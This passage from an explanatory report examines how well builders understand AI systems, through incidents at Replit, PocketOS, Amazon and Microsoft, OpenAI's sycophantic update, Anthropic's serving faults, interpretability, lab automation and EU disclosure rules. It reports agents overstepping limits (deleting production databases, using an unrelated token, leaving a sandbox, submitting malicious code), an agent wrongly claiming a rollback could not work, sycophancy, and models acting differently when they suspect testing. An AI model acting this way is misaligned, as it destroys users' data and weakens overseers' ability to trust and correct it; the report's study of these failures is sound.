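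According to Fortune (2025), the agent first told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that covers "any database changes", so a user who knew the feature would have had good reason to doubt the agent's answer.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation appeared in many news stories, but a model's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

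Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect customers even if they don't understand the agent any better.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how the company he founded lost its database in April 2026:

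1. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software.
3. To do so it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.
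4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know it could delete anything else. He also didn't know that deleting the volume would delete the backups, although this was in Railway's documentation. And he wrongly expected the agent to obey the project's written safety rules.

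Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is plausible, though he is saying it in hindsight. He also complains that Railway gives every token full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token covered the whole account and that Railway should have made the choice of scope clearer. So narrower tokens seem to have existed, though perhaps not as narrow as Crane wanted.

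Railway's own design was also inconsistent. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

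What Crane didn't know about tokens and backups concerned ordinary software, and he could have learned it without understanding language models. Nothing in his account suggests that AI caused these gaps, which may have existed for months without doing harm. An employee stuck in the staging environment would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for a password. The agent searched without asking and exposed the weakness within a single task.

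### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire notes that the report cited four people familiar with the matter and described a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions) had allowed more than it should have. Amazon said the failure affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

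The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so Amazon doesn't deny that they were. Amazon is also right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role explains only why the deletion was possible. Amazon's statement doesn't discuss why Kiro would delete an environment in order to change it. The access problem is clearer evidence of how well the engineers understood the tool, because they were evidently wrong about what it could do with the permissions they had given it.

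The newspaper reported a second incident, which an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The cause is too unclear for the incident to count as evidence here.

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March, according to a count cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times report carried in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

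Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

The note and the reply could both be accurate, since the note covered months and the reply about a week. Job cuts could also explain any longer trend. In the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers blame them for a rise in urgent incidents, but Amazon disputes this. Nobody outside the company can determine the cause.

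The wiki incident is more informative. The engineer presumably believed that the advice described the current system. Amazon says AI wasn't the cause, and somebody who read the old page directly might have made the same mistake. But the page might have had a date on it or mentioned a tool the company no longer used, and a summary can leave out such clues.

### A Microsoft outage without AI agents

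Builders can misunderstand conventional software just as badly. On 12 November 2026 many people lost access to Outlook and other Microsoft services for most of a day. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reproduces Microsoft's statement from the next day, which said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft has given no indication that AI played any part, though the statement doesn't strictly rule out that a developer had used an AI assistant on the faulty code.

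The fault came from a Windows fix that Microsoft began installing in July on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the fix caused lock contention. Programs use locks to stop several processor cores from changing the same data at once. If too many cores wait for the same lock, the server can use up its processing power and memory while doing little work. The problem was worse on servers with more cores, but Microsoft's load tests had focused on machines with fewer.

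The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that then coincided: some servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. This combination was within the normal range, and Microsoft says it wouldn't have caused an outage without the defect.

When a server froze, the system moved its traffic to the others, as its designers intended. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding at the worst point, which they reached in under two hours. If total traffic stays constant, each remaining server carries 16% more traffic when 14% of servers are missing, roughly the share that was out of service beforehand, and five times as much when 80% are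 missing.

Microsoft had good reason to think the fix was safe, since it had passed its tests and had a three-month record, but neither had covered this combination of conditions. The safety mechanism that distributed traffic across healthy servers also spread the failure.

Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly remove one that was months old, and waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they restarted. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Exchange Online also couldn't switch to another gateway because of its scale. Hall gives a similar example from October 2025, when a timing bug in Amazon's automated management of internet addresses removed the regional address of a database service. In its published explanation, Amazon attributed the failure to a defect in the automation, not to AI-written code.

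### Would better understanding have helped?

In each case, the builder didn't know something that mattered, but a safeguard would have limited the damage anyway.

| Failure | What people didn't know | Would knowing it have prevented the failure? | Safeguard that didn't depend on knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could change live data during a freeze | Yes, if Lemkin had then kept live data out of its reach | Separate databases |
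| PocketOS | The token could delete a volume and its backups | Yes | A delay before deletion, or backups stored elsewhere |
| Amazon's cost tracker | The role allowed more than intended | Very likely | A second person's approval |
| Amazon's shopping site | The advice came from an outdated page | Probably | Limits on how far one mistake can spread |
| Microsoft | The fix could freeze servers with many cores | Yes, but it would have been hard to predict | Load tests on the newest servers |

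The "yes" answers are less impressive than they look, because after a failure everyone knows which fact mattered. Before the failure, Crane would have had to pick out one token's permissions from everything else he might have studied about his hosting company, his payment system and his own code. An hour of reading about backups would have been very useful, but he could easily have spent that hour on something else.

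A good safeguard, such as a 48-hour delay before deleting a volume, protects a customer whether an agent, a tired engineer or a thief sends the request. Safeguards still depend on someone understanding the system. Railway had already built the delay but left it off one of the two ways to delete a volume.

A better understanding of their systems would also have shortened some of these failures. Lemkin only needed to know that a rollback might work. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data.

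### When AI handles the failures

Engineers who respond to incidents have to find the cause quickly, often in a system they didn't build. Companies can give part of this work to an AI agent, which reads logs, compares recent changes and suggests a cause.

Bainbridge's worry about plant operators applies here too. If agents handle the routine failures, engineers will have had less practice when a difficult one reaches them. Engineers also learn a system by diagnosing its faults, as the developers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have done.

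One argument for using agents to diagnose incidents is that customers want the service back, and an agent can search a million log lines before an engineer starts looking. Faster diagnosis is a benefit even if the engineer learns less from it. The engineer can still learn from a good diagnosis, particularly if it points to the log entries that support it.

Both sides could be right, and the average resolution time would not show it. Take a hypothetical company with 90 routine incidents a year that take an hour each to resolve, and 10 hard ones that take five hours each. Its average is 84 minutes. If an agent cuts the routine incidents to ten minutes each, but the engineers are out of practice and need eight hours for each hard one, the average falls to 57 minutes even though the hard incidents last 60% longer. Hard incidents probably do most of the harm, so a company should measure them separately.

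Direct measurements of how well AI diagnoses failures don't yet support many firm conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, on failures of agents doing set tasks rather than failures of servers that customers were using.

The Microsoft outage gives a rough idea of how much time faster diagnosis can save. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday. Engineers began installing the fix at 7:20 on Friday, according to Office Watch. They therefore spent 15 hours finding the cause, preparing the fix and making any other attempts at a repair, then nearly nine more installing the fix and bringing servers back. Instant diagnosis would still have left those nearly nine hours, unless Microsoft could also have restarted its servers faster.

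A wrong diagnosis can make an incident longer. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer about the rollback, he might have given up on recoverable data. He could find out that the agent was wrong without understanding it, by trying to recover the data. Many diagnoses are harder to test. Restarting the wrong servers may make an outage worse, so an engineer needs to know enough about the system to judge a suggested restart before trying it.

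### Mechanisms without rates

Case reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen. The PocketOS incident, for example, shows that an agent may use a password it finds in an unrelated file. But five failures don't show how often agents do such things, because nobody has counted the occasions when they didn't. Ten deleted databases would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had done ten thousand risky tasks, but one in a million if they had done ten million.

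The cases that become public aren't typical either. Lemkin and Crane posted theirs on social media, where a deleted database and an apology from a chatbot attract far more attention than a slightly wrong invoice. The Amazon cases came out through leaks. Other companies may have had worse failures and said nothing. Errors that are easy to miss, such as a booking in the wrong San José, may never reach anyone who would report them.

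Most of the people giving these accounts also have an interest in how the incidents are seen. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway wants customers to trust it with their data, and Crane had consulted lawyers when he wrote his account. Their statements are most convincing where they admit something awkward, as Railway did about the missing delay, or where the other side agrees.

Early accounts can also be wrong. Microsoft first blamed a network capacity upgrade, then the July fix. Spiker quotes its early explanation that an "unrelated issue" had put 14% of the servers out of service, but the final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Incident databases may preserve such errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes AI-generated incident summaries. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent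 data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage, but Crane had written that Railway still couldn't promise a recovery after 30 hours, and by then his customers were working from the old backup.

Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, argues that code nobody has read will cause serious outages, but concedes that nobody can point to one caused by AI-written code. Smaller failures, such as the regressions in Bun, are easier to find. But companies rarely publish as much detail as Sumner did about Bun, so the lack of a confirmed major outage is only modestly reassuring.

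Woodruff also cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large internet companies since 2020. Nineteen of them were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. The increase doesn't show that AI caused the outages, and the tracker may have become more thorough.

Woodruff cites a figure that is closer to a rate, from Faros AI's data on about 22,000 developers. On teams that used AI heavily, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. But Woodruff notes that AI-assisted pull requests are often several times larger. If the average pull request on these teams had also grown to 3.4 times its earlier size, incidents per line of code wouldn't have changed. To find out whether unread code fails more often, a company would also have to record who read each change.

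## What AI companies know about their own models and tell those who build on them

OpenAI trained the model Peter rents and has its weights, training data and test results, none of which he can see. But AI companies still share both of his problems. They can't work out a model's behaviour by inspecting it, and AI now writes much of the code they use to train and run it.

### What the company chooses

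A company that trains a language model chooses the text it learns from and the method that adjusts its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training, known as post-training. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers using several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI decides which signals to use and how much each one counts, but the model's behaviour results from the training and nobody writes it directly.

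In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it picks one word over another. He compared training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but can't predict the exact shape that grows.

Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is a bit strong, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. He also had a reason to stress the problem, because he was asking governments and rival companies to support research that Anthropic already does. But a chief executive's admission that his company doesn't fully understand its main product is awkward, which makes it more believable.

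### Tracing one answer through a model

Amodei wanted more research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a trained model do. Studying single neurons, the units that make up the network, rarely helps, because most respond to many unrelated words and ideas. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that respond to one recognisable concept, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent.

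Anthropic's researchers have also traced how features affect each other. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the company's models answers "Austin", in roughly these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Dallas.
2. Connections that handle where places are located pass this on to a feature for Texas.
3. The Texas feature and a feature for "capital" together activate one for Austin, and the model outputs the word.

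*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the model's own explanation would be, because it shows that the Texas features helped to produce the original answer.

But the method explains only a small part of what a model does. Amodei says researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, they had found about 3%. They had also traced a small number of circuits (groups of connected features) by hand, and he expects there are millions. The Dallas paper reports that its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

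Researchers can sometimes use partial maps like these to find a fault. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic trained a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

These results date from early 2025, and the tools have had more than a year and a half to improve. Anthropic's goal then was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In late 2026 the company still relies heavily on watching how a new model behaves in tests. Peter can't use these tools on his own model because they require access to the numbers inside it. If he could, he might find out whether "San Jose" activates a California feature even when the customer has mentioned Costa Rica.

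### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

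The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

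| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each take ten percentage points from the main signal, a team that tests them separately sees the frank answer score higher than the flattering one both times. But with both changes in place, training starts to reward flattery.

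Before OpenAI released the update, its standard behaviour tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems. Some of the staff who spend time talking to each new model reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

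In hindsight, the staff's unease was the best evidence anyone had. That was harder to see at the time, because experienced testers presumably have vague doubts about plenty of updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has since said it will count behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when it can't measure them precisely.

OpenAI stopped the harm without a full explanation of it and investigated the causes afterwards. By Sunday, two days after the release, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

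### Three faults in ordinary code

A model's answers can also get worse when its weights haven't changed. In August 2025 users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three faults in the software and servers that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spreads its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
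- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. Thai words could appear in the middle of an English answer, and obvious syntax errors in code.
- In the same week, new code for choosing tokens triggered a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration.

Anthropic's engineers could read their own code, unlike the model's weights, but they still took weeks to find the faults, partly because a small fault affected some people badly and others not at all. About 30% of people who used Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a person would have a 30% chance of at least one bad request after about 44 requests. In practice the requests weren't independent, because a conversation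 that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got one bad answer after another.

Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough to show reliably whether there was a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 40% when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the model's average score falls by about a third of a percentage point. On a 500-question test, chance alone typically moves the score by almost two points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault that damaged one step of a task might not change the result. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

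The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. They didn't know that it had also been hiding another bug, in a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

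OpenAI's problem came from training and Anthropic's from engineering, but a developer using either company's models would have seen only worse answers. AI companies also share Peter's trouble in telling a model fault from a harness fault. A model's variety and ability to recover make it useful, but they also make it harder for the company that built it to notice that the surrounding code is broken.

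### Models that suspect a test

Both companies promised better tests. Since then, testing has become harder in another way, because models often generate text saying they may be in a test. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it more often generated text suggesting it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

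The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes one of its own tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of tests and suspects that it is being tested in 90% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, the model will also break the rule 3% of the time when it isn't suspicious. But if it never breaks the rule when it suspects a test, all the violations come from the other 10% of tests, where its rate is 30%. A builder who sees only the overall score can't tell these two cases apart. A company can compare the suspicious runs with the others, but a model may also be suspicious without writing that it is.

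A model's suspicion that it is being tested may or may not change its behaviour, and the institute has evidence for both. In July 2026 Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. A belief that the target was fake therefore probably doesn't explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests. Nobody knows how much.

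### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

The people who have to interpret these tests also write less and less of the software they work with. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, explains that an earlier figure, more than 80% for May, was the share of lines merged by engineers into production code that the company could attribute to Claude. The attribution has gaps, and other automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than the other 20%. Anthropic's leaders had already given a figure of 90% or more that included scripts and experimental code, so part of the apparent rise may come from different ways of counting.

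AI can write a large share of the code without engineers getting ten times as much done. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

The amount of code matters more for comprehension than the share. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and according to the October filing, code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who needed half an hour to read a day's code in 2024 would need four hours at eight times the amount, and more than 22 hours at 45 times. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if the increase is anywhere near 45 times, people can't be reading every line.

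Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. A copy of Claude now checks every proposed change before engineers can merge it. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, since engineers and their existing checks had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

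Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific types of task at the lowest level. Claude then examined how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each type on an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI.

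"Led" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. No type of task reached the top level, where AI works without human involvement, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration. An obvious weakness of the method is that Claude assessed its own contribution. Work that leaves a clear written record may also be easier to hand over than a conversation about what to try next, and the sample would miss much of that conversation. The rise since February is too large for small errors in the ratings to explain, but the exact figure is less certain.

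### What the staff know about the results

Anthropic published comments from its employees alongside the June figures. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described good days, when everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter, and bad days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster, but it replaces those conversations.

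These are a few comments the company chose to publish, so they can't show how common the feeling is. The second is close to what Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

Staff also aren't sure how much faster they have become. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a real fourfold gain would lead its author to "radically shorten" their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

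Outsiders with good access also had trouble measuring AI's effect. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on which benchmarks METR used and how, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

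Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic therefore has information that the public lacks, but doesn't fully know what it means.

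This uncertainty matters because companies promise to take precautions when their models reach certain thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks these models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

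### Is the field losing understanding or gaining tools?

The argument that AI companies are losing understanding of their own systems is that the model used to be the only kind of opaque component, and they are now surrounding it with code and experiments that people follow less closely. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI's staff could list the changes they had made and reason about how these might have combined. A company whose agents had chosen the changes, written the code and run the tests would first have to find out what the agents had done. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic measures AI-led research partly because people could fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are. Anthropic also describes a future in which rare misbehaviour becomes more frequent and less understood as each model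 helps build the next.

Agents already do far more than people can watch. In August 2026 Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000 before the agents could act. IT之家 reports that other systems flag about 100,000 conversations a week for a closer look and send roughly the 50 most serious to a person. Whether those are the right 50 depends on the automatic filters. If the filters share a blind spot, as OpenAI's tests did in 2025, nobody will review the serious cases they miss.

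The same agents may also help builders understand their systems, because they are good at finding things out. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. It tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of an estimated two to three days. Interpretability also depends on AI, because no team of people could label 30 million features by hand. Amodei describes using a model to work out what each one means.

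AI can also run some of the research on keeping AI under control. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

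Both views can be right, because researchers can learn more about models while the models grow even faster. Suppose researchers identify 120 million features, four times as many as in 2025, in a model with eight times as many concepts. The share of concepts they can identify would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that interpretability is winning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists evaluation methods among the things struggling to keep up with AI.

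A person can also have an answer without understanding it. The engineer with the crashing jobs may have learned less about the system in two hours than in three days of searching, which would fit the lower quiz scores in Anthropic's own experiment on learning a new library.

### What suppliers tell developers

Little of this reaches Peter. For a major new model, a company usually publishes a system card, a long document on what the model can do, how the company tested it for safety and what went wrong in the tests. For a smaller update, it may publish only short release notes. It also announces when it will retire old versions and reports faults on a status page. Silent changes to a model may not appear in any of these.

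The two post-mortems show what such notices can leave out. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. It promised to describe the known limitations of later updates, even small ones. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes of the three faults and put fixes in place. A developer who had spent August rewriting a prompt to get better answers might have been trying to fix a problem caused by Anthropic's servers.

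But both companies eventually published detailed explanations. Willison, who had called OpenAI's first notice "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on an outage. Such explanations help developers know what kinds of failure to expect, although they come only after the damage is done.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. In the edition published in December 2025, the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large American laboratories came in the middle. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people use the models after release. The 2025 edition had some tougher questions and scored several companies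 for the first time, so the fall in the average overstates how much more secretive any one company became.

Even a high score measures how much a company discloses, not how well it understands its model. IBM could answer nearly every question on the index and still be unable to explain why a model named the wrong city.

### The European duty to inform developers

In the European Union some disclosure is compulsory. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build on them, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to give these businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, while protecting the supplier's trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

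- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system a developer can build it into
- its release date, licence and rules on acceptable use
- its architecture and number of parameters (learned numbers)
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions a developer needs in order to use it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the supplier selected them

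The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, suppliers have until August 2027 to comply. Most free, open-source models are exempt. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Peter could benefit if his company sells trips in Europe. Suppliers that signed the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act have also agreed to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. But most items in Annex XII are facts a supplier can look up, such as the maximum length of an input. The list doesn't include error rates or a notice each time the model's behaviour changes. Those could fall under the general duty to explain limitations, depending on how strictly the Commission interprets it.

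### When the supplier doesn't know either

No law can make a company disclose what it hasn't found out. OpenAI's release notes in April 2025 didn't mention that it had begun to train the model on users' ratings, which it knew and could have disclosed. They also didn't mention that the model had become sycophantic, which OpenAI would have had to discover before it could tell anyone.

Peter's own questions divide in a similar way.

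| Peter's question | Could OpenAI answer it? | Is the answer on the Annex XII list? |
|---|---|---|
| How long a conversation can the model take? | Yes | Yes |
| What kinds of text did it learn from? | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Did the model or its servers change last week? | Yes, if it keeps good records | Not specifically |
| Were last week's answers worse? | Perhaps, after an investigation | No |
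| How often does it confuse cities that share a name? | Only if somebody has tested this | No |
| Why did it choose California this time? | Probably not | No |

OpenAI could test the model on cities that share a name and publish the error rate, but that rate would be for OpenAI's own test prompts. Peter's instructions, his customers' records and the way his harness shortens conversations all affect how often his assistant books the wrong city, and OpenAI has never seen most of them. Peter is therefore better placed than OpenAI to measure his assistant's error rate, although he knows far less about the model.

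A supplier can report the limits of its knowledge even if it doesn't understand its model. In April 2025, OpenAI could truthfully have written that it had no release test for sycophancy and that some testers thought the new version felt slightly off. A developer building an app for people in distress would then have known to wait, or at least to try a few conversations first.

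## Tests of ways to restore understanding or do without it

People who asked for explanations did fairly well on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, but they had chosen to ask, so the explanations may not be the reason. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) removed that choice for some participants by blocking generated code until they had explained it.

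### Making people explain the code

The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build a course sign-up app. Sankaranarayanan randomly divided them into three groups of 26. One group worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in Cursor. The third had the same tools, but whenever they tried to add more than a line or so of generated code, the editor prompted them to explain its logic and how it handled changes to the data the app tracks ("state updates").

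GPT-4o graded each explanation from 1 to 5, and the editor accepted the code at 3 or above. An explanation that only described what happens on the screen scored 1. To score 3, people had to say how one part of the code affected another. If they scored below 3, GPT-4o asked guiding questions and they tried again. They needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected explanations just repeated variable names or the wording of the prompt.

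Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a bug in everyone's app. The bug stopped the app from waiting for the server to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
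| People who fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Share who failed to fix it | 31% | 77% | 38% |

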